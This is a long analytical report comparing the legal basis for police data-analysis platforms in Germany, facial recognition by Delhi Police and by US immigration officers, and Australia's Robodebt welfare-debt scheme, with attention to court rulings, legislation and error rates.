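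The court found the precautionary power unconstitutional in both states. It struck down Hamburg's immediately but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because Hesse's police relied on the power regularly and had not used it as broadly as the law allowed. Until then, the police had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger people or the state, and justify each analysis in writing. They also had to exclude data from phone surveillance, undercover investigators and other highly intrusive sources.

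The power to analyse data to avert a danger stayed in force in both states. The court did not examine it because the complaints about it were inadmissible. Based on Hesse's figures, the ruling affected about six in seven uses of the platform.

German legislatures must now set the basic limits on data and methods themselves. They can leave technical details to the authorities, but only if the authorities document and publish the rules they write. British police forces have much more freedom to write their own rules.

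### New state laws and new complaints

Hesse amended its law in 2023, and the federal government and other states began preparing their own laws, which Bäuerle describes as a wave of legislation. The court had ruled out powers with inadequate limits, not the software itself, so states that wanted to use Gotham now had detailed guidance for writing a law.

Bergemann and Kinz (2026) argue in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that many of the new laws do not follow those instructions closely. They find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the options the court gave them, especially the choice of which datasets to include. The GFF, which challenged Hesse's amended law in June 2024, similarly says the state's legislature left essential rules to the police. In their opinion for the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten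 Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) also criticise the law for leaving the methods open and raise concerns about how anyone could audit the system.

In July 2025 the GFF filed a complaint against Bavaria's Article 61a. Both cases were still pending in 2026. The court declined to hear the complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia in February 2026, after the state extensively amended its law. The decision offers little guidance on the amended version, which still allows the police to use Gotham.

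Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that bringing the data of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders together in a permanent pool is a serious interference, even if nobody searches it. He thinks the lack of storage periods and of any threshold for adding a person's data is enough to make the laws unconstitutional. The 2023 judgment partly supports him, since it treats joining separate datasets as part of the interference. If the court agrees with him, stricter conditions for searches will not be enough, and states will have to decide whether data about people such as accident witnesses belongs in the pool at all.

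Baden-Württemberg began acquiring the software before it had a law for it. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, the interior ministry instructed the police's technology office in October 2024 to use Bavaria's framework contract, which is open to every state. The law was still a draft in August 2025, when the GFF commented on it. Legislators who vote after the purchase are under some pressure to allow the software to be used.

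The product itself has had little outside testing. As of the interview in heise online's *Police data analysis*, no data protection authority had tested it in live operation in any state. The only known review took place in Bavaria. Its results are secret, and the supplier has continued to update the software.

### The police case and the federal bills

The police have a serious case for these tools. Hesse's government argued that police can miss signs of a planned crime when data is held in separate systems, and cited problems with the flow of information during the murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group. It also said that investigators often have little time to work through ever larger amounts of data in different formats. The court accepted that automated analysis could produce useful information that less intrusive methods could not provide as effectively. Dirk Peglow, who chairs a detectives'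 union, complains that without such systems his colleagues fight criminal networks with the methods of 20 years ago. He also wants the states to quickly pass rules that comply with the constitution, so he disagrees with the critics mainly about how tight those rules should be.

The figures in the judgment show that Hesse's police use the platform a great deal, but not how many crimes it helped to prevent or how often it led investigators to the wrong person. Both numbers would help a legislature decide how much data about uninvolved people the police should be able to search.

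The federal government has been trying to obtain similar powers for several years. A 2024 security package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, and the governing coalition collapsed before it could try again. In 2025 the Bundesrat called for a rapid rollout of an analysis platform for the police. In April 2026 a new government presented three bills that would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to analyse large amounts of data and search for faces on the internet. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) would add automated analysis across separate proceedings to the Code of Criminal Procedure. That would be a significant extension, because police could use the Hesse power only to prevent crimes, not to prosecute them.

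The Bundestag, the federal parliament, first debated the bills on 8 July and heard eight experts on 21 September (Köver, 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*). Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, called the powers up to date and praised their technology-neutral wording. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP said authorities could retrieve sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions.

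Nearly all the experts from outside the police wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who trains federal officials, considered data analysis probably the most powerful instrument put before the legislature in 25 years. He said the rules still needed basic work. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, adds that the bills leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy.

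Link's praise for technology-neutral wording is hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment. The court will read such wording as permitting everything future software can do, and will set the conditions accordingly. The government could keep the open wording and limit analysis to identifiable dangers to weighty interests, or allow analysis before such a danger is identifiable and name the permitted data and methods in the statute.

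On 20 October 2026, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the federal powers as planned. Parliament may approve them before the court decides whether the current laws in Hesse and Bavaria are constitutional.

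## India: facial recognition in Delhi and a court order about missing children

Delhi Police have used facial recognition to look for missing children and rioters, and to check a protest crowd for people with criminal records. In January 2020 the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group, used India's right-to-information law to ask what law allowed this. The police cited *Sadhan Haldar v. NCT of Delhi*, a High Court case that a father had filed over his missing daughter. They also said they used the software to match faces in investigations, according to *Delhi Police*, a page from Panoptic, the IFF's project on facial recognition.

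### What the High Court ordered

The High Court was pressing the police about missing children before Haldar's petition. In February 2017, according to the legal digest Manupatra's *Delhi HC Slams Police Over Missing Children* (2017), it asked about software that could compare a photo of a child believed to be lost with a database of missing people. Early in 2018 the children's charity Bachpan Bachao Andolan offered to supply such software for free. Two judges told the police to try it for two weeks and report the results in an affidavit, according to Business Standard's *Police to try using software to track missing children*. The software came from a foreign company, and Identity Week reported that the judges turned to it because the government could not quickly develop its own.

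The first results looked excellent. *Technology helps police identify 3,000 missing children in four days* (Hudson, 2018) reported that police checked about 45,000 children that April and recognised 2,930 as missing. Some lost children are too young to give an address, so comparing photographs is a sensible way to look for their families.

Sadhan Haldar's daughter disappeared in July 2014, aged 13. On 28 November 2018, in *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi* (2018), Justices Hima Kohli and Manoj Kumar Ohri of the Delhi High Court told the police to form a special team to find her. They also demanded figures on missing children for each district since January 2016 and asked why the police's standing order on missing people set no deadlines for the first 48 hours. The judges did not mention facial recognition in that order. The following month, they asked how, and in how many cases,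 the police had used facial recognition software to track missing children since 2016, according to The Hans India (2018).

These directions all concerned missing children. Panoptic, a critic of the police, accepts that the court in *Haldar* authorised the police to obtain the technology, but only to trace such children and reunite them with their families. Ordering a trial of the technology for that purpose neither forbids nor authorises other uses.

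In January 2019 the court complained that the software had not helped solve any missing-child case, while more than 5,000 children who had disappeared over three years remained untraced, according to Manupatra's *Delhi High Court Slams City Police Over Facial Recognition Software* (2019). That August, a lawyer for the Ministry of Women and Child Development said the software sometimes matched missing boys with girls. The court told the police to find out whether a better version existed, according to Manupatra's *Delhi High Court Directs Delhi Police to Upgrade Facial Recognition Software* (2019).

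According to Panoptic, the accuracy reported to the court was 2 percent in 2018 and less than 1 percent in 2019. These figures are hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. They could be the share of searches that located a child, in which case many failures may involve children whose photos were in no database. If they are instead the share of matches that were correct, nearly every match was wrong. Under either definition, the figures don't suggest that the software is ready for criminal investigations.

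### From missing children to riot suspects

By 2019 the police were already running face searches on other groups. The News Minute's *Explained* describes an Indian Express investigation from that year that found three datasets. One contained more than 150,000 "history-sheeters", people the police keep on file as repeat offenders, and another contained 2,000 terror suspects. The police compiled the third, of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", from footage of protests.

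After the riots in northeast Delhi in February 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,900 faces of people inciting violence. The police had a serious reason to use it, since they had a great deal of footage and many unknown suspects. But an investigation by The Wire, cited by The News Minute, found that the police had relied solely on facial recognition to identify people accused of rioting.

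The IFF asked about accuracy, arrests and the riot cases. The police refused to answer, citing an exemption for commercially confidential information. The Central Information Commission, which hears RTI appeals, found the refusal "untenable" and told the police to reply again, ThePrint reported.

In their new replies, dated 25 July 2022, the police said they treated similarity scores above 80 percent as positive matches. According to The Hindu's *Explained*, they called lower scores "false positive" results that needed corroborating evidence, and did not explain why they chose 80 percent. Outlook India's *Explained* reported that the police used matches above the threshold to arrest alleged rioters.

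A score of 80 percent does not mean an 80 percent chance that the match is correct. Products calculate similarity differently, so an 80 percent threshold may be stricter in one than in another. The police rule is also wrong to require corroboration only for weak matches. Strong matches need it too, because software can give a high score to a suspect's brother, as it did in London. If a weak match is really a false positive, the police should drop it.

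According to the IFF, the RTI replies also showed that the police had made no privacy assessment before introducing the technology. In *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026), the opposition legislator A.A. Rahim notes that the police said in the replies that the system was generally restricted to cases of missing people, heinous crimes and dead bodies. Yet six weeks earlier, on 9 June 2022, a Delhi Police order had authorised its use to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". When a member of parliament asked about the system in 2025, the home ministry cited that police order as its basis, although the official authority had originally been a court case about missing children.

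### Why Puttaswamy requires a law

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right under Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. The state may restrict it only if a law permits the restriction, the aim is legitimate and the means are proportionate. A restriction that no law authorises fails the first of these requirements and is invalid, whatever its benefits.

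The Indian test first requires a valid law, whereas British litigation about police cameras has mostly concerned whether the rules were clear enough. Rahim argues that the legislature must have enacted the law and that a police standing order does not qualify. The Supreme Court took a similar view of police regulations in *Kharak Singh v. State of U.P.* (1963), when it struck down night visits to the homes of people under surveillance. The home ministry had the same problem with a national face-matching system. It cited a 2009 Cabinet note as authority for the system, but the Carnegie Endowment (2020) objects that such a note is a procedural document, not law.

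The missing-children trial is the easiest use to defend because a court had ordered it for a short period and a narrow purpose. In the riot investigations, the police could have relied on their general powers to investigate crime, which might well cover comparing a face in riot footage with photos they lawfully held. In 2020 they cited *Haldar* instead, which is a much weaker argument. Screening a crowd is harder to justify because most people in it are not suspected of anything and because the June 2022 order is not legislation.

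The government could still argue that a general statutory duty to prevent crime is enough, much as English judges accepted a constable's common-law power. Indian courts would then have to decide how specific the law must be. Even if the government won that argument, it would have to show that its use of facial recognition was proportionate. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2019 ruling in which the Bombay High Court held that invoking law and order or security is not enough.

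### The challenge in Telangana

An early test case came from the southern state of Telangana. During a Covid-19 lockdown in 2021, police in Hyderabad stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, and asked him to remove his mask. They photographed him without giving a reason and despite his objections, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. He challenged the state's use of facial recognition, arguing that no valid law authorised it, and in January 2022 the Telangana High Court asked the state to respond, the legal news site Bar and Bench reported.

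The city's police commissioner, C.V. Anand, defended the system in an affidavit as a standalone tool for preventing crime and identifying suspects and missing people (MediaNama, 2023). He called it entirely legal and denied that officers used it covertly or without consent (Jha, 2023, *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*). His claim about consent is hard to reconcile with Masood's account. Even if the system is useful, *Puttaswamy* still requires a law to support it. No ruling seems to have followed the affidavit, so the case has so far done little to settle the question.

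### Delhi's cameras since 2025

Delhi's system has meanwhile grown, and the IFF estimates that about 25,000 cameras now feed into the police network. When Shah opened the latest phase in February 2026, the police said 2,100 AI-enabled cameras were working and that they planned to add 10,000 in all. Official and press accounts of the face database range from 20,000 known criminals to about 350,000 records. The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* reports that the police also have a minibus with four roof cameras that patrols high-crime areas. A special commissioner, Manish Kumar Agarwal, told the newspaper that the system helps find wanted criminals who are in hiding.

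In June 2026 students and other protesters began a sit-in over a leaked exam paper at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site. The police put four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits. Rahim says officers also used a camera van and smart glasses that matched faces. Jain (2026) reports in *No Excessive Force Used Against Student Protesters, Parliament March Was Illegal* that the police counted more than 30,000 protesters in the area on 20 July, when a planned march on parliament led to clashes.

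The police told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that they called it a proportionate way to keep order and protect life and property. They also said that the system does not create or keep profiles of everyone present, and that the database covers people accused of serious offences, not traffic violations.

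The system scanned every face that passed, as the British cameras do, though the police may well be right that they keep no profile of peaceful protesters. The police described the people in the database as accused, so a record does not necessarily mean a conviction. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* points out that the figure does not mean these people committed offences at the protest. The police said 92 of the 2,873 were linked to more than ten cases each, which is a better argument for the system than the total.

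Some of the 2,873 people flagged may not have been at the protest. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in ten million comparisons, a rate chosen only for illustration, checking one person against 350,000 records would produce a false match about 3.5 percent of the time, or roughly 1,000 false matches in a crowd of 30,000. Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* describes a check of official records for 205 of the people flagged. At least 25 were in Delhi prisons on the dates when the system placed them at the protest. Civilsdaily is an exam-preparation site reporting someone else's work, and the 205 may not be typical, so the error rate remains uncertain. The police could easily check the claim against prison records.

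### What the newer statutes allow

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022 gives the police their best statutory argument, but only for the database. By Rahim's account, it lets them take "measurements" from people convicted, arrested, held in preventive detention or ordered to give security for good behaviour. The police told the Supreme Court that they comply with statute in holding the biometrics of people in the system. Even if they do, the Act does not cover a student who walks past a camera and belongs to none of these groups. Britain's Home Office has a similar gap in its authority for immigration scans. The Act itself is being challenged in the Supreme Court.

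The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives protesters little protection. It has broad exemptions for law enforcement and state security, and lets agencies process data without consent where necessary for functions authorised by law. The rules issued under it in 2025 set standards for state bodies that process data to provide benefits, services and licences, but those standards do not cover police cameras. Even where the police are exempt from data protection duties, they still need a law that authorises them to scan faces.

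### The protest cases

Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, brought a case in the Delhi High Court over the filming at Jantar Mantar. The government replied that the police routinely film every protest, and called a claim to privacy in a public place "ironical" (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*). Its lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, added that hundreds of protesters were posting videos themselves. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about filming alone, but the police can also search their database for the people they film, which protesters cannot do. The main judgment in *Puttaswamy* also goes against the government's broader argument, because it accepts that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in public.

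On 28 July the High Court suggested that Ghosh file a new petition after studying the police's procedures and the data protection Act (Prasad, *Jantar Mantar Protests*, 2026). Rahim went to the Supreme Court the same day. He wants the police to stop using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law authorising it or, failing that, to carry out an impact assessment before each deployment. On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear his case with earlier petitions (The Pioneer, *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest*, 2026).

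On 3 November the Supreme Court called for a response to a plea against facial surveillance at designated protest sites. *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?* (Jain, 2026) reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy in a public place. If the judges find that people in a crowd have no such expectation, the police may not need a specific law to scan them. Otherwise, the government will have to show stronger legal authority than a police order.

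## United States: border face scans used on city streets

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces on the street and search government records for a match. The app relies partly on a face-matching service that Customs and Border Protection developed for airports and border crossings, where Congress had ordered biometric checks. Congress has not passed a law specifically about using it elsewhere. Illinois and Chicago sued over the scans in January 2026. On 30 November a federal judge dismissed their case without deciding whether the scans are lawful.

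### How Mobile Fortify works

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a phone app that scans a person's face and shows the officer biographical details and any order for the person's removal from the country. The officer can also take fingerprints with the phone's camera or photograph an identity document. The phone sends the data to CBP, which passes it to government matching systems. These systems return "possible matches" and the records attached to them, according to DHS AI Explorer, a third-party copy of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) AI inventory. DHS includes CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country.

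The search covers several databases, according to the State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), including the Traveler Verification Service (CBP's face-matching system for ports), Border Patrol records of people it has apprehended, and a DHS database of immigration histories. The underlying collections hold 1.2 billion images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though a frequent traveller may appear in many of them. The advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) says the results may include immigration judges' decisions and information about family members.

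Reason (2025) reported that the government keeps each new photo for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen. DHS wrote in a February 2025 document that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent".

A Wall Street Journal reporter watched officers use the app in Lake Worth, Florida, in July 2025, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*. A state trooper had stopped two men from Guatemala. ICE officers photographed them and learned that one had received a notice to appear in immigration court. Without the app, they would have needed the man's real name or his fingerprints to find that out.

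### What Congress ordered at the border

In a 2004 law passed after the September 11 attacks, Congress called "completing a biometric entry and exit data system" essential to keeping terrorists out. The law, now at 8 U.S.C. § 1365b, also requires the system to collect biometric data from departing travellers who had to provide it on arrival.

CBP developed the Traveler Verification Service to carry out this instruction. A camera at the port photographs a traveller, and software compares the picture with passport and visa photos and with images from earlier border inspections. Illinois and Chicago do not object to this use. They point out that CBP published privacy assessments for each new phase, the last of which, in November 2018, ran to 49 pages. Citizens could decline to be photographed. If they agreed, CBP kept the picture only until it had verified their identity.

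In October 2025 DHS issued a final rule that lets CBP photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country. The rule strengthens the legal basis for face matching at ports but adds little legal support for scans on city streets. Officers had already been using Mobile Fortify for about four months when DHS issued the rule.

Face scans at the border and on the street differ most for citizens. An American flying home from abroad could decline a face scan at the airport. If immigration officers stopped the same person on the street, they could photograph them without consent, and DHS would keep the photo until the 2040s.

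### The power to ask about immigration status

ICE had used facial recognition for years, but it first used the technology to identify people in the field in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. The most obvious older authority for this is section 1357(a)(1) of title 8, which dates from 1952. It lets immigration officers, without a warrant, "interrogate any alien or person believed to be an alien" about their right to be in the country. An officer who asks someone's name can check the answer against government records. On this reading of the law, the app does the same check faster, and works even if the person lies.

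DHS has explained the app's purpose more clearly than the legal authority for using it. The February 2025 document was a privacy threshold analysis, a first review that DHS uses to decide whether a system needs a fuller assessment. It gave the app's purpose as "to identify aliens who are removable from the United States". DHS reasoned that agents need the app to find out a person's citizenship because they do not know it when they first meet them. The passages that Illinois and Chicago quote from the analysis name no statute. When the app was new, Biometric Update reported that DHS had not issued formal rules stating which legal authorities justified its use.

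The department's reasoning is partly consistent with the power to question. An officer can believe that someone is foreign without being sure, and checking is a sensible way to find out. But the analysis also lets agents use the app on "associates" of the person they encounter, and collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status". If an officer has no reason to think an associate is foreign, the wording of section 1357(a)(1) does not cover that associate.

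People can decline to answer an officer's question about citizenship, but they cannot decline a face scan when the officer photographs them from a few feet away. The photograph also leaves a record, while an unanswered question might not.

Officers may talk to anyone who is free to leave, but they also need reasonable suspicion to detain a person briefly. Tom Homan, the White House "border czar", said agents can rely on "articulable facts" such as a person's location, occupation and physical appearance, according to Straight Arrow's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Gregory Bovino, who commanded the operation in Chicago, claimed the power to question "anyone anywhere in the United States", according to the complaint. A face match made during a stop cannot justify the stop, because the officer did not have that information when it began.

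Taking the photograph probably raises fewer Fourth Amendment problems. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court reasoned that nobody can expect their face to be "a mystery to the world". That reasoning helps the government defend looking at a face or photographing it in public, but it helps less with a search that connects the face to years of travel and immigration records, especially now that the Court has limited warrantless access to phone location data.

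### What Illinois and Chicago argued

The lawsuit, filed on 12 January 2026, challenged several practices from Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration enforcement campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. On face scans, the state and city argued that Congress had allowed DHS to collect biometrics only in certain circumstances. They cited provisions on three groups:

- visa applicants, who must provide photographs under section 1201(b);
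- travellers passing through entry and exit points, under sections 1365b and 1731(a);
- people in removal cases, under section 1357(f).

The third provision is the most important for scans inside the country. It requires officials to fingerprint and photograph "each alien 14 years of age or older against whom a proceeding is commenced". A regulation, 8 C.F.R. § 236.5, links these steps to the notice to appear, the document that starts a removal case. The plaintiffs conclude that DHS may collect biometrics away from the border only after a removal case has begun. With Mobile Fortify, officers scan people first and use the scan to decide whether to start a case.

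Section 1357(f) is weaker support than the plaintiffs suggest. It requires officials to photograph one group and does not forbid them to photograph anyone else, so the government could argue that it only sets a minimum. The plaintiffs can answer that a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that Congress would have had little reason to specify whom to photograph if officers could already photograph everyone.

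The claim is also too broad as written. Another provision, section 1302, requires many non-citizens who stay for 30 days or more to register and give fingerprints, even if nobody is trying to remove them. But it covers people who apply to register, and has no provision for photographing people on the street. A narrower argument would be more convincing, namely that Congress has described particular groups and occasions for collecting biometrics, and a street encounter is not among them. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to choose the best reading of the law without deferring to DHS.

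The plaintiffs also argued that the policy was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual ground for challenging a poorly reasoned agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. They contrasted the app with the programme at ports, where citizens could opt out and CBP soon deleted their photos. This argument could succeed even if the statutes allow some scans inland. DHS could reply that checking a willing traveller is different from investigating a suspected immigration violation, but that difference does not obviously explain why DHS needs to keep a citizen's photo for 15 years after confirming their citizenship. Winning on this ground might achieve little, because DHS could adopt the same policy again and give better reasons.

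Illinois also relied on its own constitution, which protects privacy more strongly than the federal one. The state argues in the complaint that without a warrant, the government can compel people to provide biometric information only through a grand jury subpoena based on individual suspicion. State law generally cannot stop federal officers from doing what federal law authorises, so this argument depends largely on the first one.

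### The government's answer and the ruling

In February 2026 the government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. It said the court lacked jurisdiction and the complaint failed to state a claim, meaning that the plaintiffs would not be entitled to win even if all the facts they alleged were true. It filed the motion on 16 March.

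Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring it to court. Many agents had left the state by the time Illinois and Chicago sued, and Ellis found only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct", according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026). She added that she "does not condone" the administration's actions during the operation.

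A feared return of agents in 2026 had not reached the scale of the original campaign, according to The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). Judge Ellis noted that a federal appeals court had already thrown out her order in a related use-of-force case.

The state and city have until 1 February 2027 to file an amended complaint. Ellis advised them to focus on policies in which they have a direct interest and which agents are enforcing when they file. The face-scan claim could meet the enforcement condition if agents still use Mobile Fortify in Illinois. A direct interest is harder to show, because the photographs are of residents and not of the state. A citizen whose picture DHS still holds might have a better case, because DHS is keeping the picture whether or not agents come back.

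### Scans of citizens and mistaken matches

The complaint alleges that DHS has used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. It also describes encounters with three people who told agents they were citizens. The court dismissed the case before either side could prove its facts.

Jesus Gutierrez was walking home from the gym in Chicago when two agents stopped to question him. He said he was a citizen but had no identification with him. The agents put him in their car, handcuffed him and scanned his face, then acknowledged he was a citizen. In October 2025, agents in Aurora, Illinois, stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school. One said he was 16 and a citizen but didn't have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy. Later that month, agents pulled over a man on his way to work and asked him to remove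 his hat so they could "run" his information.

The Gutierrez case also shows why officers might want the app. A quick scan can clear a citizen who isn't carrying papers, and this one may have shortened his detention. But the agents had already handcuffed him, and their mistake put his photograph in government files for 15 years.

Cox's outlet, 404 Media, reported that the app misidentified one woman twice. Neither that report nor the figure of 100,000 uses gives an error rate. Calculating one would require DHS to publish how many scans returned a match and how many of those matches were wrong.

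*ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, argues that Mobile Fortify produces leads and cannot positively identify anyone. At the FBI, an examiner reviews such leads, but an officer using Mobile Fortify may have to judge a match within minutes while holding the person scanned.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The person may have entered the country without inspection, or may be a citizen who has never had a passport or crossed a border. Officers who treated a failed search as evidence of unlawful presence would put such citizens at risk.

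Bloomberg News reported that agents had also scanned American protesters. The power to question people believed to be foreign offers little support for those scans unless an officer has reason to doubt a particular protester's citizenship.

### The safeguards DHS withdrew

In September 2023, DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set department-wide rules for face recognition. It required DHS to test the technology for unintended bias and several oversight offices to review every new use. It also barred officials from treating a match as the sole basis for enforcement action. According to the complaint, DHS had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, the same month as the privacy threshold analysis for Mobile Fortify.

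The directive gave citizens a right to opt out of face scans only outside law enforcement, so it probably would not have let someone refuse a scan during an immigration stop. Its rule against relying only on a match would have helped more, because officers would have needed other evidence before arresting anyone the software had misidentified.

Ban the Cams says that removing the directive and weakening privacy reviews allowed DHS to approve the app quickly. The dates are consistent with this claim, but they do not prove why officials withdrew the directive. DHS could withdraw it without asking Congress.

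DHS still had to follow the statutes on privacy assessments and public notices that had caused trouble for the FBI. According to Biometric Update, a threshold analysis is meant to determine whether a new system needs those documents. In November 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and other groups wrote to the department's chief privacy officer that DHS had no full assessment specific to Mobile Fortify, although it had determined in its own threshold analysis that it needed one. Illinois and Chicago similarly allege that the existing assessments and notices seem to have been written for other technologies.

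A proper assessment would require officials to explain in public why they collect the photos, who can see them and how long they need to keep them. A judge could use the same information to decide whether the policy was reasonable. The assessment would not, however, give DHS a power it lacks.

### Demands and bills in Congress

Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, demanded in September 2025 that ICE stop using the app. A second letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025), repeated the demand on 3 November and described serious risks to privacy and civil liberties. Such letters put pressure on an agency and can lead to the release of documents, but they do not legally require it to stop.

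Democrats also introduced bills in early 2026. One, from Representative Bennie Thompson, would generally confine the app to ports of entry, which would settle the main legal dispute in Illinois while leaving the border programme in place. Another, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition at all. Republicans held the majority in both chambers of Congress at the time.

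### Face scans by local police

DHS has been extending the technology to local police. CBP released a face-recognition app for state and local officers in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In June 2026 Cox obtained an internal DHS document about a plan to give such an app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 departments in 32 states. Some local police already had access that month (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

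These departments take part in a programme under section 287(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which Congress added in 1996. The section lets the federal government authorise trained local officers to carry out some immigration duties under federal supervision. This gives DHS a clear basis for involving local police, but only to perform an immigration officer's duties. If immigration officers have no authority to scan faces inland, local officers cannot gain that authority through a 287(g) agreement.

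The planned app would compare a face with more than 250 million DHS and visa records held in parts of the Traveler Verification Service, Biometric Update reported. The local officer would receive a text message with an instruction, such as not to detain the person. This would expose less personal information than Mobile Fortify does, but the officer would be less likely to notice a mistake because the message would include no name or history to check against the person's own account.

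Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the DHS document "embarrassingly cursory" and told Cox that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make. The 1996 law requires training in immigration enforcement, so his objection depends partly on how well ICE prepares the officers. He also warned that the scans would make communities less safe. Illinois makes a related argument for its TRUST Act of 2017, which bars state and local police from enforcing civil immigration law. The state says residents who fear deportation are less likely to report crimes or help investigators.

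## Australia: automated welfare debts under existing social security law

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used software to calculate whether people had been overpaid welfare and to demand the money back. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It is a useful case because the official record shows in unusual detail how officials dealt with doubts about their legal authority. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes many of the emails officials exchanged while designing the scheme.

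### How income averaging created debts

People on benefits reported their earnings for each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, usually as a total for a much longer period. The software compared the two. If they differed, Human Services told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit for each one. This method is called income averaging, or "smoothing".

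Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and receives benefits from January to June. They correctly report no income while on benefits, so they owe nothing. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If a fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by A$500, the software calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. A 10 percent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, brings the debt to A$7,150.

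The result depends on the employment dates the employer reported. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the inquiry's report, explains that the software often averaged income over that period. If the employer in the example had reported July to December, all the income would have fallen before the benefits began and there would have been no debt. But employers' dates could be wrong, and even with correct dates, averaging misstated the fortnightly income of a casual worker who had many shifts one fortnight and none the next.

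Averaging can also make a debt too small, but Human Services' own analysis of 866,857 records found that it increased debts by about 13 percent. According to the inquiry, the results of a 2015 pilot implied that 60 percent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averages.

### What the Social Security Act required

Under the Social Security Act 1991, the benefit for each fortnight depended on the income a person "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight. Human Services therefore could not establish that it had overpaid someone in a particular fortnight without knowing their income for that fortnight, which an annual total does not show.

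The rule's purpose was to support people when they had little or no income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, points out that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. People who did so often had uneven earnings, and averaging is least accurate for them.

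Welfare agencies had used averaging for more than 30 years, but as a last resort. Experienced officers first contacted the recipient and asked employers for details. If they still could not find the fortnightly figures, they might use an average, often with the recipient's agreement that it reflected their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this practice had apparently led to few, if any, overestimates or complaints.

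Robodebt made the tax data the main evidence and left it to recipients to disprove the debt. Some had to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time that they would need to. The software also treated someone who never saw the request the same as someone who had hidden income.

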